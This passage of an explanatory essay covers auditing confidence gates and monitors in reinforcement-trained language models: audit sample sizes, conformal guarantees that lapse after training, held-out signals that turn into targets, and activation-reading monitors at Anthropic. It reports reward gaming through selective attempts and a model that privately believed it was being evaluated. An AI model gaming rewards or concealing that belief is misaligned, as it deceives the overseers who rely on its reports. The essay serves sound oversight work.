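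The developer can separate these effects by scoring the original model on the same 800 questions. In this example, it would also have an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.60, so the signal hasn't deteriorated and the model hasn't learned any new answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov used this comparison on their checked runs at a payoff ratio of 0.95. By the end of training, 90% of the models' certificates for underivable puzzles were valid. The original model's rate was 78% on the puzzles the trained models attempted and 77% on all of them. So about 11 points of the gain were real improvement, and only 1 point came from choosing easier puzzles.

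The lottery runs, which rewarded certificates without checking them, gave the opposite result. Once attempts had become rare, those that remained were on easier puzzles, and 84–87% of them were valid. The original model had succeeded on such puzzles 85–95% of the time, so the high rate doesn't show progress.

### Auditing both sides of the gate

All these measurements need labelled answers from the trained model. An audit should take one random sample of the answers that passed the gate and another of those it withheld. User reports can't replace the second sample, because users see only the answers that passed (the selective-labels problem). The developer can also sample questions the model declined and make it answer them, which can show whether it declined questions it could have answered. Che and colleagues did this with a model that had almost stopped answering easy questions, and found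 that it could still answer them correctly.

The graders shouldn't see the confidence score or the gate's decision, since either could sway them in doubtful cases. Ideally they should also use a different method from the grader that supplied the reward, or the audit will repeat that grader's mistakes. The audited questions must stay out of training too, because if the developer fine-tunes on the corrected answers, the next audit on the same questions will partly measure memorization.

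How many answers to label depends on the error rate the developer needs to rule out. If the true error rate among passed answers is u, the chance of finding no errors in n random answers is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 300 gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If 300 passed answers contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For n answers with no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need 473 answers in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

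Larger error rates are harder to estimate precisely. For the original gate in the example, 300 passed answers would contain about 60 errors, which puts the error rate between roughly 15% and 25%. If 90 of 300 withheld answers were right, the gate would be withholding between about 100 and 140 right answers per 1,000 questions.

If the developer combines the samples to estimate AUROC or overall accuracy, each answer needs a weight that reflects its group's share of real traffic. Otherwise, a gate that withholds 5% of answers would appear to withhold half.

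### Why a conformal guarantee can lapse

Some gates come with a statistical guarantee from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error limit. Suppose a developer collects 99 wrong answers, sorts them from lowest to highest confidence, and sets the threshold at the 95th. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing above the threshold is therefore at most 5%. (This limits the share of wrong answers that pass, which isn't the same as the share of passed answers that are wrong.)

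The argument works for any distribution of scores, but it requires the old and new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Training breaks this condition because the new answers come from a changed model. The effect can be large. Before training, the frozen probe misread about 1% of the easier puzzles, so a threshold set to let through 5% of the underivable ones would have been no higher than the old cutoff. In the collapsed models, the same threshold would have let through at least 55% of them.

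A guarantee may still hold after training, for example if wrong answers keep the same scores or get lower ones. The developer can find out only by labelling new answers. Resetting the threshold with those answers renews the guarantee, provided the questions weren't used in training. It lasts until the next update, which for Cursor's Composer could be five hours later.

### How a second signal becomes a target

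Labelling is slow, so a developer may also want a second signal that can be computed for every answer, such as a probe kept out of the reward. Prasad and colleagues kept their monitoring probes separate for this reason. If the rewarded signal improves while the second one gets worse, the model may be learning to satisfy the reward without becoming more accurate. The second signal is most useful if it misses different errors from the first. Two probes trained on the same labels and the same layer's activations are likely to miss the same errors.

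If a developer repeatedly uses the held-out signal to choose checkpoints, the signal becomes an optimization target, even though no gradient passes through it. Suppose one checkpoint makes 50 confident errors and the held-out signal flags 40 of them, while another makes 70 and the signal flags 30. A developer who picks the checkpoint with fewer flags gets the one with more errors, and the number missed by both the gate and the held-out signal rises from 10 to 40. Using the same signal to choose settings or decide when to stop training makes the problem worse.

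Selection can also bias labelled audits. If 20 checkpoints all have a true error rate of 1%, and the developer audits 300 passed answers from each, there is a 63% chance that at least one sample contains no errors. The usual bound on the error rate doesn't apply to a checkpoint chosen because its sample was clean. The developer could label about 600 answers per checkpoint to cover all 20 comparisons, but choosing with one sample and then auditing only the winner with a new one takes fewer labels. If the winner fails and the developer chooses another checkpoint, the second sample has also become part of the selection.

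### A test before the main training run

He et al. propose a test that a developer can run before committing to a model. It uses the collapse that majority-vote training usually causes. The developer trains a copy of the model on its own majority votes and records the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those the true answers would have given. A model whose most common answers are usually right should take longer to collapse.

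Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between the model's accuracy with one attempt and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

To reduce the training the test required, the researchers used an unstable setting, with mini-batches of one. The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps each, 662 in total. They estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on the true answers. The order of the models stayed roughly the same under different settings.

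The test is less conclusive than it sounds. Three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues state that the method needs no true answers, which is correct only for the training. They define the collapse by comparing rewards with true answers, so a developer needs at least some labelled problems to measure it.

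The test also predicts gains in accuracy, but the researchers didn't examine whether models that collapse later keep more reliable gates. The test could help a developer choose which model to train, especially if confidence will be part of the reward, but it can't replace an audit after training.

### Reading activations at Anthropic

AI companies now have a stronger reason to monitor activations. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A gate that relies on written reasoning could therefore lose information.

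*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates activations into text. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. Such cases are a reason to audit a confidence gate on answers from ordinary use as well as from recognisable tests.

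*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, warns that the descriptions invent specific details, although recurring themes are more trustworthy. It recommends using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing those with other methods. Describing a single activation also takes hundreds of tokens, which would be a lot of computation for a gate that has to check every answer.

Lindsey writes that the shift away from written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic wants these monitors for catching misbehaviour, and success at that would be weak evidence that they catch honest mistakes. A description of the activations might help explain why certain errors pass a confidence gate, but the developer would still need labelled answers to measure how many do.
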